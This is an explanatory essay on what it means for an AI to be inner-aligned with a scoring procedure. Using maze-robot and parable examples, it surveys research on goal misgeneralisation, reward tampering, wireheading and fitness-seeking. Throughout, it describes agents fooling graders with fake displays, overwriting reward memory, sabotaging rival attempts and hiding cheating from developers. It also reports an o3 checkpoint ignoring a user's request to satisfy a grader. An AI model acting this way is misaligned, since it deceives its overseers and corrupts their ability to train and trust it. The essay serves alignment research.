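# Inner Alignment with a Specified Objective: What It Would Take for an AI to Care Mainly About a Given Procedure's Output

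## The specified objective and the agent trained on it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers distinguish two ways a system's goal can go wrong. Outer alignment fails when the objective the designers write down doesn't capture what they want. Inner alignment fails when the trained system pursues something other than that objective, which can happen even if the objective is fine. Both problems arise because engineers shape a neural network's goal indirectly, by writing a procedure that scores the network's behaviour and running an algorithm that adjusts the network until the scores go up. They have to find out afterwards what the trained network pursues.

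Inner alignment can be defined precisely for any scoring procedure. Let P be a procedure that outputs a number, such as a reward function, a suite of software tests, or a human judge giving marks out of ten. An agent is inner-aligned with P if it cares primarily about making that number high. The definition does not require high numbers to be good for anyone.

### A robot in a maze

Suppose designers want a small robot to reach gold coins. They build mazes that each end at a gold coin, and one designer watches through one-way glass. The watcher presses a reward button if the robot seems to have solved the maze legitimately and then touched the coin. This example comes from Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), an essay mostly critical of the distinction between inner and outer alignment.

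The robot's behaviour comes from a policy, a rule that turns what the robot observes into actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs a probability for each available move. The robot then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which probabilities it outputs for each image. An episode is one run through one maze, from the start until the robot touches the coin or time runs out. All the actions in an episode share one reward, the number that training uses to update the network. The reward is 1 if the watcher pressed the button and 0 if not.

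At first the robot moves more or less at random and most episodes earn 0. Now and then it blunders into the coin and the watcher presses the button. The training algorithm then goes back over the episode and shifts the weights, so that the moves the robot made become somewhat more probable in the situations where it made them. In the simplest algorithm of this family the update is

θ ← θ + α · R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

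where θ stands for the weights, α for a small step size, R for the episode's reward, and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the policy gave to the action aₜ in the situation sₜ. With R = 0 nothing changes. With R = 1 every move in the episode gains some probability, the useless detours included, but over thousands of episodes the detours wash out and the moves that lead to the coin remain.

A loss is the same kind of number with the opposite sign, so training pushes it down. Minimising −R · Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) gives exactly the update above. For a language model that learns to predict text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word.

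By the end of training, the robot heads straight for the coin in maze after maze. Its learned goal could still be gold coins, any metal disk, the far end of the maze, or the press of the button. All of these goals earn the same reward on the training mazes, so no one can tell from the reward record which one the robot learned.

### Two definitions and four cases

In an appendix to the essay, Turner defines outer and inner alignment in a way that separates the objective from the agent. Outer alignment, in what he calls its literal sense, requires a real-world procedure P that generates high numbers only if good things are happening. Inner alignment with P means ensuring that "the AI primarily cares about optimizing P's output, in some reasonable sense".

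"Real-world" means that P is an actual process. In the maze, it consists of a person, a pane of glass, a button and a wire. "Only if" is a one-way condition, so a procedure that never produced a high number would technically satisfy the first definition but be useless. In Turner's usage, an agent "cares about" P's output when it chooses between courses of action based on what P will output.

The first definition describes a procedure and applies whether or not any agent exists. The second describes an agent's relation to a procedure, whether the procedure is good or bad. So a case can meet both definitions, only the first, only the second, or neither, and the maze can illustrate all four.

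| | The robot cares mainly about P's output | The robot cares mainly about something else |
|---|---|---|
| **P is high only when the robot honestly reaches a gold coin** | It fetches coins, since nothing else raises the number | It runs to the far end of the maze, coin or no coin |
| **P is high whenever the watcher believes the robot reached a gold coin** | It fits a convincing video display over the window and collects button presses | It wants gold coins and keeps fetching them, or it wants silver ones and fetches those |

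The top row is a stipulation. Turner argues that no physically built P belongs there, because an agent with enough access could raise P's output by altering the machinery that computes it. He grants that in chess, where the whole board is visible and a program can check who won, it makes sense to just reward winning.

Video games are close enough to the top row to use in experiments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and a coin sits at the far right, with obstacles between them. The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or has used 1,000 time steps. This is about as sound as a P gets, because the designers want the character to get the coin, the reward is given for getting it, and the character's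 moves cannot affect the code that computes the reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran competently to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. The same thing happened in a maze game where the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was.

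Goal misgeneralisation differs from a general loss of competence in a new environment, and Langosco and colleagues define the difference formally. A trajectory τ is the record of what a policy did in an episode. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that trajectory if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over the candidate reward functions, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if it came from a device following some fixed rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward in the new environment is low but, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The policy then acts as if it had a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The team computed both quantities in a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on further experiments, whose results fit "move right" better than "move to the wall" as a description of the agent's behaviour.

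The remedy they found is informative. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level during training were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The reward function was the same throughout. Only the levels changed, and with them the goal the agent learned, so the soundness of P plainly does not settle what the agent will pursue. (Strictly, the improved agents may care about coins and not about the number that coins bring. Within the game the two never come apart, so no result there could show which.)

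An agent in the bottom right-hand cell of the table can behave better than one in the cell to its left. Turner works through this case in a dialogue with an imagined version of Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the original definitions, and the real Hubinger accepted it as a reasonable picture of his views. A robot could fool the watcher with a fake display, but if training has produced a robot that wants gold coins, it has no reason to. The imagined Hubinger agrees that the trick is harmless in principle, but adds that in practice designers would need more reward data to rule out a desire for silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception. An agent that is inner-aligned with P is therefore not necessarily well behaved, since if P is the foolable watcher, the inner-aligned robot is the one that cheats.

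The two failures can also occur together, as the robot that prefers silver coins under a gullible watcher shows. The inner alignment entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, warns that even experienced researchers often cannot tell which of the two they are looking at. Naming P beforehand removes part of that difficulty because it makes clear which objective each question concerns.

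### How the terms developed

The vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything; its designer did that. A training algorithm is an optimiser, and the criterion by which it selects networks is the base objective. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimiser too. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek prefix meaning the opposite of "meta", and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.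 The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

Hubinger and colleagues use another maze as an example. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. On those mazes, this is equivalent to a reward of 1 for reaching something red. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors or the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call it pseudo-aligned if it goes to the red objects, because its objective agreed with the base objective only on the training mazes.

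Turner's definition differs from this in two ways. First, it does not require the trained network to be an optimiser, as the 2019 problem does, and for many real networks nobody knows whether that condition holds. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind it. The agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline that picks at random among three rightward moves, and that margin might come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Such an agent may contain no search, and hence no mesa-objective to compare with the base objective. It is easier to tell that the agent is not inner-aligned with P, since whatever moves it is not P's output. Second, P can be any procedure, whereas the base objective is by definition the criterion used in training.

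In 2020 Hubinger narrowed the term and fitted it into a larger scheme. An agent is impact-aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. It is intent-aligned if perfect pursuit of the goal it appears to have would be impact-aligned. An objective is outer-aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is intent-aligned. By then people were using "inner alignment" for any case in which abilities carry over to new situations and goals do not. Hubinger gave that broad idea the name objective robustness and kept inner alignment for mesa-optimisers alone. The parts connect through three implications:

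- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

Capability robustness means the agent remains good at pursuing its apparent goal in unfamiliar conditions. The implications hold in one direction only, so a system can be safe without being inner-aligned.

The 2020 definition of inner alignment is also weaker than Turner's. It requires only that perfect pursuit of the mesa-objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. An optimiser that wants coins for their own sake meets this requirement in CoinRun even if it has no interest in reward, but to be inner-aligned with P in Turner's sense, it would have to care about the number P outputs. Hubinger's condition for outer alignment is weaker too, because it concerns only models that do optimally on the objective,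 while Turner's literal version rules out any high number in a bad situation, even one below the maximum. Turner also doubts that "infinite data" has a clear meaning when an agent's choices determine what data it sees. For example, someone who likes candy and swears off dentists will never collect reward data from the dentist's office.

Hubinger's later formulation, which Turner quotes, is the closest to inner alignment relative to P. It defines the inner problem as explaining why training will produce a model that optimises for the loss or reward function it was trained on. But Hubinger privately gave Turner another reading, in which the model should have the goal that the reward function describes, so rewarding gold coins should produce an agent that wants gold coins. The robot that loves coins and ignores the button succeeds on that reading but fails relative to P if P is the button.

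Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he mostly uses the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for a two-step strategy. The first step is to develop an objective that captures what humans want well enough. The second is to build a system that has internalised that objective, or at least does no optimisation beyond pursuing it. He conceded that "objective" means something different in each step. The objective in the first step ranks whole systems or behaviours, while the system needs something that ranks actions. In the maze, the watcher scores a run after it ends, but the robot has to compare left with right before it moves. Christiano also doubted that the problems would in the end divide into outer and inner ones. He said that assuming an agent will internalise its training objective means assuming a "magical ingredient".

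Step two is close to inner alignment with P, but nobody following the plan would want a system to internalise the objective unless step one had produced a good one. Turner, who thinks the plan trades one hard problem for two harder ones, states the inner problem so that P can be arbitrarily bad. His wording is weaker than Christiano's in one respect, because "primarily" leaves room for minor concerns besides P, while "no optimisation beyond" the objective does not. It is stronger in another, because a system that optimises nothing would meet Christiano's condition but could hardly count as caring about P's output.

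More recent usage no longer refers to objectives. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. A model could be inner-aligned in this sense without caring about any score, and a model that cared only about its score might not be inner-aligned if the right reasons for good behaviour include concern for people.

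P need not be the signal that trained the agent. Turner writes of aligning an agent either to its loss function or to an external grading procedure. He imagines an AI that proposes plans and a grader that estimates how many diamonds a very smart person would expect each plan to produce. If the AI searches for whatever plan gets the highest estimate, it is inner-aligned with the grader, no matter which signal trained it to search that way. The distinction also matters for language models. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, learned by minimising its error in predicting text. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope points out that a user can nonetheless prompt it to select hard examples for its own future training, which works against low prediction error. This is evidence that GPT-3 is not inner-aligned with its training loss, but it does not settle whether GPT-3 is inner-aligned with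 a different P, such as the score a judge gives its essays.

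## What counts as the output of the procedure

In the maze, "P's output" could mean several things. It could be the 1 that appears in a cell of computer memory when the watcher presses the button. It could be the result of applying the watcher's way of judging to whatever shows through the glass. It could be the verdict the watcher would give with full knowledge of what happened in the room, which may differ from the verdict actually given. Or it could be the robot reaching a gold coin, which the designers meant the 1 to indicate. These agree on an ordinary training run, so a robot could come out of training caring about any one of them.

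### Four candidates

Turner's essay discusses a similar ambiguity in the word "loss". People use it for the physical computation that produces a number during training, for the mathematical function that this computation approximates, and for a function that supposedly "encodes" what the designers want. They also claim that an agent cares about achieving low loss. Turner would keep the physical and mathematical senses and drop the talk of encoding. He thinks anyone who claims that an agent cares about low loss should specify exactly what it cares about. A text-predicting model might want a low value in a memory register, or it might want its predictions to come true. If it wanted only the low value and could write to the register, it would not need to predict anything.

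The number in memory is the most literal candidate for P's output, but even this divides into several things a model could care about. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, breaks the reward process into stages. Sensors collect data about the model's behaviour, a person or program evaluates the data, the result is stored in memory, and the training algorithm uses it to update the weights. Carlsmith mostly groups the stages together because they are correlated during training, but he adds that models that care about different stages might behave very differently later on. For example, one might tamper with the sensor readings, while another might tamper with the evaluator or the database.

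Leo Gao, in *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, argues that an agent inside the world cannot care about reward as such. In a textbook diagram, reward reaches the agent through a channel outside the environment. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of its environment, so it can only care about some physical fact, such as the value in a register or the misfiring of one transistor. Gao allows that a policy could care about a register with no connection to the training algorithm, though training would not select for it. If Gao is right, the claim that a robot wants reward is incomplete unless it specifies which physical fact the robot cares about.

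As a mathematical function, P assigns a number to every possible input, whether or not any machine ever computes that number. The input could be a plan, a view through the glass or a whole history of the world. For the maze, let f(v) = 1 if the watcher, by their present standards, would accept the view v as an honest run to the coin, and 0 otherwise. Bribing the watcher changes what happens to the button but does not change f, just as painting over a calculator's screen does not change the sum of 2 and 3.

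*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes an agent that scores its plans by the current reward function. In one test game, purple nodes on the board describe the reward function, and the agent can change them. The description initially favours diamonds, so the agent heads for the diamond. It leaves the nodes alone because changing them would not raise any plan's score under the current description.

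An idealised verdict is what the watcher would conclude after seeing everything relevant, without being deceived. No one ever computes this verdict, so an agent that cares about it has to estimate it, much as an executor estimates what the deceased would have wanted. Turner's diamond grader, which has a very smart judge, is similar, but intelligence is a weaker idealisation than full information, because a very smart person can still be wrong about a plan.

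The last candidate is the coin itself, which the designers wanted the number to track. Arbital's *Environmental goals* uses an apricot instead. The designers want a real apricot on a plate, and they reward the agent for putting one there by giving it a certain pattern of sensory input. Write E for the hidden state of the environment and S for what the agent's camera shows, which is a complicated function of E. An agent that cares about apricots ranks values of E, while an agent that cares about the picture ranks values of S. If an apricot and a good photograph of one produce the same S, the second agent has to rank them equally.

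### The robot at the glass

We can tell all four kinds of robot apart if we add three opportunities to Turner's fake display over the window, which is not enough alone. The first is access to the memory cell that holds the reward. The second is a plainly visible hole in the maze wall that leads straight to the coin, though the watcher would consider using it cheating. The third is an evening when the watcher has gone home and the equipment is off. Suppose that each opportunity comes up separately, and that using the display, the memory cell or the hole is easier than solving the maze.

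| What the robot cares about | Display for the window | Access to the memory cell | Hole in the wall | Watcher gone home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number in memory | Puts it up | Writes in the largest number that fits | Solves the maze properly, since the watcher is looking | Has nothing to gain from any route |
| f, the watcher's present standards applied to the view | Puts it up | Leaves the cell alone | Solves the maze properly, since the view would look wrong otherwise | Still makes the view look right |
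| The verdict of a fully informed watcher | Has no use for it | Leaves the cell alone | Solves the maze properly, since the hole is cheating | Solves the maze properly |
| The gold coin | Has no use for it | Leaves the cell alone | Goes through the hole | Takes the easiest route to the coin |

The robot that cares about f will stage a display for a window with nobody behind it, because f has a value for every view, but it has no reason to edit the machine. If f took the whole state of the room as its input, staging the display would be useless too. So anyone who proposes that an agent care about a mathematical P also has to specify what P is a function of.

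In the terms of Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, putting up the display would be input tampering, changing the watcher's standards would be reward function tampering, and writing to the memory cell would be wireheading. Gao considers wireheading about as close as an agent inside the world can get to maximising reward.

Language models often work where no grader is present. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training (a network that scores outputs), a program that marks a test, or a monitor that checks the model once it is in use. According to the paper, when no grader is present, the approval that the model was tracking is undefined. This is true if the model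 tracks actual verdicts, but a model that tracks what a grader *would* approve of still has a target.

Something like the display happened in a real experiment. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a robot gripper, reported by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This is probably the "camera-duping incident" that Turner's imagined Hubinger mentions when he warns against ignoring foolable rewards. A gripper that cared about grasping would be unlikely to behave this way. The behaviour is weak evidence that the gripper cared about the picture or the score, since reward could have strengthened the same habit in a network with no goal at all.

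An agent may not be able to work out for itself which reading is right. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns about its goal from observations can never separate "the message from the referent". *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, gives their example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and tries to maximise it. Its past rewards have always matched both the box and the camera image. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent puts a piece of paper showing a different number in front of the box. It then gets a reward equal to the number on the paper, so it drops the hypothesis that reward follows the box and works from then on to control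 what the camera sees.

In this experiment the agent correctly learns that its reward is wired to the camera. It learns nothing about what the designers wanted the reward to stand for, and it could not learn this from further rewards. But the argument assumes an agent that already wants reward and is only unsure what determines it, and the maze robot does not start out that way. Turner notes that in ordinary training the network never receives the reward as input; the reward is only used to update its weights. A network that receives only camera images has no record of past rewards to compare with anything.

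### The goal that a reward describes

Carlsmith uses the term "training saint" for a model that meets Hubinger's private definition by having the goal that the reward function describes. Carlsmith compares a model that aims at the reward process to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of good widgets.

The two goals are easy to confuse because one piece of code can express both. Suppose the reward function is a single line that sets the reward to 1 if the robot touches a gold coin. The line describes an event, the robot touching the coin, and running it also produces the 1. A robot whose goal is the described event wants to touch the coin and doesn't care whether the reward is then set to 1, while a robot that cares about reward wants the 1, and touching the coin is one way to get it.

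The two robots would behave differently if the designers told them that from tomorrow the line will read "silver coin". The robot that cares about reward would start looking for silver, while the robot with the described goal would keep collecting gold and might even resist the change. Højmark and colleagues report a similar case in a late checkpoint, or saved intermediate version, of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training. The user asked for an odd number, but metadata revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the request in order to satisfy the grader. The team chose the transcript for its clarity, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Like the announcement, though, it separates doing a task as its author meant it from getting the mark for it.

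With the watcher and the button, there is no code to read. The presses fit "gold coin" and "metal disk" equally well, so what the reward "describes" depends on who interprets it. Turner makes this complaint about loss functions in general. But he finds Hubinger's definition fairly lax and objects to it less than to the demand that an objective be safe to optimise directly. Under Hubinger's definition, the designer only needs an objective that seems to encode coin-grabbing, and training then has to instil a desire for coins.

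The drawback is that if the designer has fixed the reward to look like the goal, something other than the reward must make the network learn "coin" and not "disk". Turner suggests inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions before others. The choice of training levels is another possibility, as in CoinRun.

### How much time the output covers

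An agent that cares about the number in memory could care about the number it gets for its current action, for the whole episode, or for every episode it will ever take part in. Alex Mallen distinguishes several of these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026).

In the maze each episode ended with one reward, R, and training gave every move in the episode the same push. Many training set-ups hand out rewards along the way, and the algorithm then credits each action only with the rewards that follow it. Their discounted sum is the return:

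Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + ...

Here rₜ is the reward for step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The basic update rule then has Gₜ in the place of R:

θ ← θ + α · Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

In a two-step episode with γ = 0.9, the robot earns 1 and then 0 if it turns left at the start. If it turns right, it earns 0 and then 1.05.

| First move | Rewards | Total for the episode | Return on the first move |
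|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Right | 0, then 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 |

A robot that cares about the episode's total reward turns right, while one that cares about the return on its current action turns left unless the discount factor γ exceeds 1/1.05, or about 0.952. The total is, by stipulation, an undiscounted sum. Mallen uses "reward on the episode" only for a single reward at the end of an episode and considers the term inapplicable when there are several rewards.

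Language models usually get just one reward, at the end of the episode. With no discounting (γ = 1), the return on every action then equals that reward, so the two motives produce the same behaviour and we can't tell from the training record which one a model has.

Discounting alone does not give a robot that cares about return conflicting goals at different time steps. The definition of return can be written Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Once the robot has acted at step t and collected rₜ, only γGₜ₊₁ is still undecided, and the choices that maximize it are the same ones that maximize Gₜ₊₁. The robot therefore has no reason at step t to restrict its choice at step t+1.

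Actions can conflict when training credits them by different standards. Mallen discusses a technique that adds an overseer's approval of each action to that action's return. Suppose the second action in an episode can earn either a reward of 0.7 with no approval or a reward of 0.5 with 0.3 of approval. The approved option gives the second action a higher return, 0.8 against 0.7. But the first action's return includes only the reward, so it would be higher if the second action earned the 0.7. In Mallen's terms, all the actions in an episode are unconditionally allied for a seeker of reward on the episode, while each action is allied only with itself for a seeker of return on the action.

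An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, so it may not coincide with one conversation or one run of a program. In Mallen's example, a model does a task and then has to confess to any cheating. If the confession gets a separate reward, it is a separate episode. Carlsmith instead defines an episode roughly as the stretch of time beyond which training doesn't penalise a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. By this definition, a game of chess might not be an episode, although programmers often call it one.

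### Reward, return and influence

Reward and return are two links in a longer causal chain. An action brings reward, reward enters into return, and return determines how strongly training reinforces the action. Reinforcement in turn gives the motive behind the action more influence over what the model does in deployment, when people put it to work. Mallen calls an agent a fitness-seeker if it wants that final influence or something shortly before it in the chain. The word "fitness" is borrowed from evolution, and refers to whatever gets a pattern of behaviour selected. He describes three central cases:

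- A reward-on-the-episode seeker chooses actions that raise the reward on the current episode.
- A return-on-the-action seeker chooses whatever raises the return on the current action.
- A deployment influence seeker wants to be the one doing the work in deployment, by whatever means, and will give up reward for it.

Suppose a coding model finds a bug in the program that marks its work. Exploiting the bug would earn full marks, but the developers would be sure to notice and withdraw the model. A model that seeks reward on the episode would exploit the bug anyway, while one that seeks influence in deployment would accept a lower mark to avoid being withdrawn. Without such a bug, both would try to do well on the task. The example doesn't show which motive training is more likely to produce.

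Mallen excludes some neighbouring cases from fitness-seeking. A habit of hard-coding the answer to a faulty test is reward hacking, which comes too early in the chain. A schemer falls past the end of the chain, because it wants something that influence would bring. Less obvious fitness-seekers include an agent that wants its reward to be high relative to other attempts. Some training algorithms make several attempts at the same task and reinforce each one according to how far it beats the average. A score of 0.5 against an average of 0.2 is then reinforced more than a score of 0.9 against an average of 0.8. An agent that cared about its lead would therefore gain by sabotaging the other attempts, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do.

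These agents differ in which P, if any, they are inner-aligned with. The return-seeker is inner-aligned with a procedure that computes Gₜ, and its choice between left and right shows that it is not inner-aligned with one that adds up the episode's rewards. The influence-seeker raises a score when that helps it get selected and lets the score fall when that helps more, so it does not care primarily about any procedure that only scores its behaviour. One could treat selection itself as P, but few people who talk about inner alignment mean that.

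The time span and the kind of output also vary independently. Mallen uses "reward" loosely, for the variable in the training code or for something that comes just before it, such as the score a reward model would assign. So a reward-on-the-episode seeker could care about either the variable or the evaluator's score. If it cared about the variable used to update the weights and found a bug that let it overwrite that variable, it would do so even if the tests failed and the logged reward stayed low.

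*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* describes a model that cares about reward beyond the current episode, for a larger "self" such as every copy that shares its weights. This model might cheat on a task and then not confess when asked, even though an honest answer would earn more reward, because a confession could lead the developers to fix the loophole for future copies. The agent with the camera cares about an even longer period, since it wants the camera to see a 1 forever. Carlsmith thinks people move too easily from reward within the episode, which training directly pushes a model to maximise, to reward over all time.

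A model may care about the procedure's output only over a short span, such as reward on the current episode. That model may then be deployed, where there is no current episode and no reward. Mallen thinks its behaviour there is ambiguous, but he finds it quite plausible that the model would act as though it were still in training.

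## What it means to care primarily about that output

Even after the designers of the maze robot decide which output they mean and how much time it covers, they still have to say what it would take for a robot to *care* about that output, and to care about it *primarily*. Turner's definition requires only that an agent do so in "some reasonable sense". Researchers use "care" in at least three senses, and an agent can care about P in one sense but not in another.

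### Three accounts of caring

On the structural account, an agent cares about P if it is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense and P is the objective its search uses. Whether this is so depends on the algorithm the agent runs, and we cannot determine it from behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, the behavioural objective, for the goal that an ideal method of inferring goals from actions would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, since we can always write down an objective that gives 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to anything else. A mesa-objective, the objective used in a trained network's own search, is more informative. The network computes its actions from it, so we should expect the network to keep pursuing it in unfamiliar surroundings. This expectation assumes that a system that searches will have coherent aims,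 and Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

The structural account is easy to apply when engineers build the search themselves, as they did in TreeQN, a network that looks ahead through a tree of possible futures before it acts. If a network has learned its own way of choosing actions, someone first has to find the search inside it.

The dispositional account avoids this problem by making no claim about mechanisms. Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set it out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They call a pattern inside a network an X-seeker if it favours actions that it believes will lead to X. This models how the network turns inputs into outputs, and nothing in the network has to look like a belief or a motive. X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. An X-seeker doesn't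 have to maximise X, and may only tend to choose actions that lead to more of it than usual.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that this account is flexible enough to fit any behaviour, since each X can simply be the action the system takes in a given context. They count this as an advantage because it lets them treat goals and rote habits in one framework. A harder problem is that a change in belief can look like a change in desire. In one of their examples, an AI that wants to please its developers gets a poor reward because it refused to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might make it want to hard-code answers, or it might leave the wish to please intact and instil the false belief that the developers like hard-coding. The AI hard-codes either way, and the difference shows only if the developers convince it that they don't want hard-coding.

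Turner's explanatory account concerns what the agent's planning is for. Someone who wants a fun evening may think of a few plans and pick the one that feels best. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner argues that finding a highly rated plan is a side effect in this case, because the person was looking for fun. Someone whose only aim in life was to find the plan he would rate as the most fun would instead be planning for the sake of the rating.

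Turner calls this second kind of agent a grader-optimiser, meaning that its main or only aim is to raise a grader's score. So an agent that is inner-aligned with a grader is a grader-optimiser. The term describes how a trained agent makes decisions, so designers can use a grader throughout training without producing a grader-optimiser. The grader also does not have to exist. For example, an agent could devote itself to finding plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly.

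A thermostat does not care about P's output on any of the three accounts. Suppose P gives a room ten marks every hour, minus one for each degree the temperature differs from 20. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees will score almost perfectly. But it does not search, and it has no beliefs about marks, so if P's target changed to 25 degrees, it would still heat the room to 20. The marks play no part in explaining why the heating comes on. A neural network could learn similar habits, and we could not then tell from a high score whether it cares about P's output.

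### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's parable is about two children who are much harder to tell apart. A mother has a son who fools around and gets into trouble at school. She wants him to take his education seriously and have a good life, and Turner gives her two unrealistic ways to change him. She can make him care intensely about doing what she would rate as working hard and behaving well, which produces what Turner calls evaluation-child. Or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces value-child.

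Every day each boy chooses a plan. Evaluation-child has a fairly good mental model of his mother, and he runs plans through it. The model predicts what would happen, rates the hard work and the good behaviour separately, and adds the two ratings. He picks the plan with the highest total he can find. Value-child predicts where a plan will lead and drops it if he expects to end up slacking off.

At first both boys study and behave, and the mother relaxes. Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realising it she gives better ratings to plans that bring her son near the gym. So he works slightly less and spends more time there, while value-child keeps working.

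As evaluation-child gets smarter still, he writes out step by step how his mother judges things and discovers that her procedure gives strange results in unusual cases. If he writes certain symbols on a spare blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns ten million, while a good day at school gets an eight or a nine. He wants the highest rating, so he has a strong reason to do this. Value-child, who is now equally smart, thinks about how his values might change as he grows up. He tries to prevent such changes because they would make him work less hard. He sometimes fails, for example by eating so much candy that he comes to like it more than he intended.

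Both boys eventually become superintelligent. Evaluation-child can then recite an argument so persuasive that his model of his mother returns the largest number it can hold, and his conduct no longer has anything to do with school. Turner says value-child may well go wrong too, since exactly what a superintelligent agent values matters a great deal, but he would not do so by looking for ways to fool his mother's judgement.

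Some readers doubted that a mind like value-child's could exist, so Turner wrote a speculative account of his first day. His friends are talking about a video game before class. He predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about the game during maths and will learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. He reasons about how much he will learn, not how highly he or anyone else will rate the day. He can still make terrible mistakes. One reader imagined him learning some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that value-child might do something that foolish, but added that the boy is not looking for such errors.

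If P is the mother's rating of a plan, the three accounts give these verdicts:

| | Structural: does its search rank options by P? | Dispositional: does it favour what it believes will raise P? | Explanatory: is a high P the reason for its planning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat-like habit** | No, it has no search | No, it has no beliefs about P | No, the score is a by-product |
| **Evaluation-child** | Yes, through his model of his mother | Yes | Yes |
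| **Value-child** | No, he ranks plans by work and behaviour | Seemingly yes, until ratings and hard work come apart | No, the rating is a by-product |
| **Planner whose code calls P** | Yes | Yes, if P is a function of plans | Disputed |

Value-child's entry in the dispositional column shows a weakness of that account. He knows that hard work pleases his mother, so on an ordinary day he favours exactly the actions he believes will raise her rating. We need a situation like the one with the gym teacher to see that he isn't choosing them for that reason. Some experiments use the same idea. They change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

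### A planner whose code calls P

It is easy to write a program that generates plans, runs P on each and carries out the one with the highest score. Turner and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, could not agree about a program of this kind, even though it seems as clear a case of caring about P as there could be.

Turner sketched code for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with the plan of doing nothing, generates five possible changes, and adopts one if it raises the number of diamonds the agent predicts. Then it repeats this. Shah pointed out that the loop does nothing except increase D(c(p)), where c(p) is the predicted consequences of plan p and D counts the diamonds in them. He asked why this agent was not a grader-optimiser with D as its grader.

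Turner replied that using an evaluator is different from thinking about one. An agent that uses the diamond evaluator D might consider the plan "study my diamond evaluator and find something that makes it give a huge number". The agent predicts that this plan would produce few diamonds, so D gives it a low score and the agent rejects it. If D were replaced with a function D′ that uses the same predictions to return *what the diamond evaluator will output*, the new agent would give the plan a high score and carry it out. Although both programs call a function and look for high values, D scores plans on the diamonds they would produce, while D′ scores them on the evaluator's output.

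Shah was not persuaded that much followed from this. He argued that both agents choose plans by the output of some predictive model, and that the second agent could turn out fine if the evaluator inside D′ is good at detecting attempts to trick it. Turner answered that the two agents would also come up with different plans, because training that rewarded high evaluator outputs would have taught the second agent many tricks for getting them. But he admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction, and that none of the definitions he had tried was sufficient.

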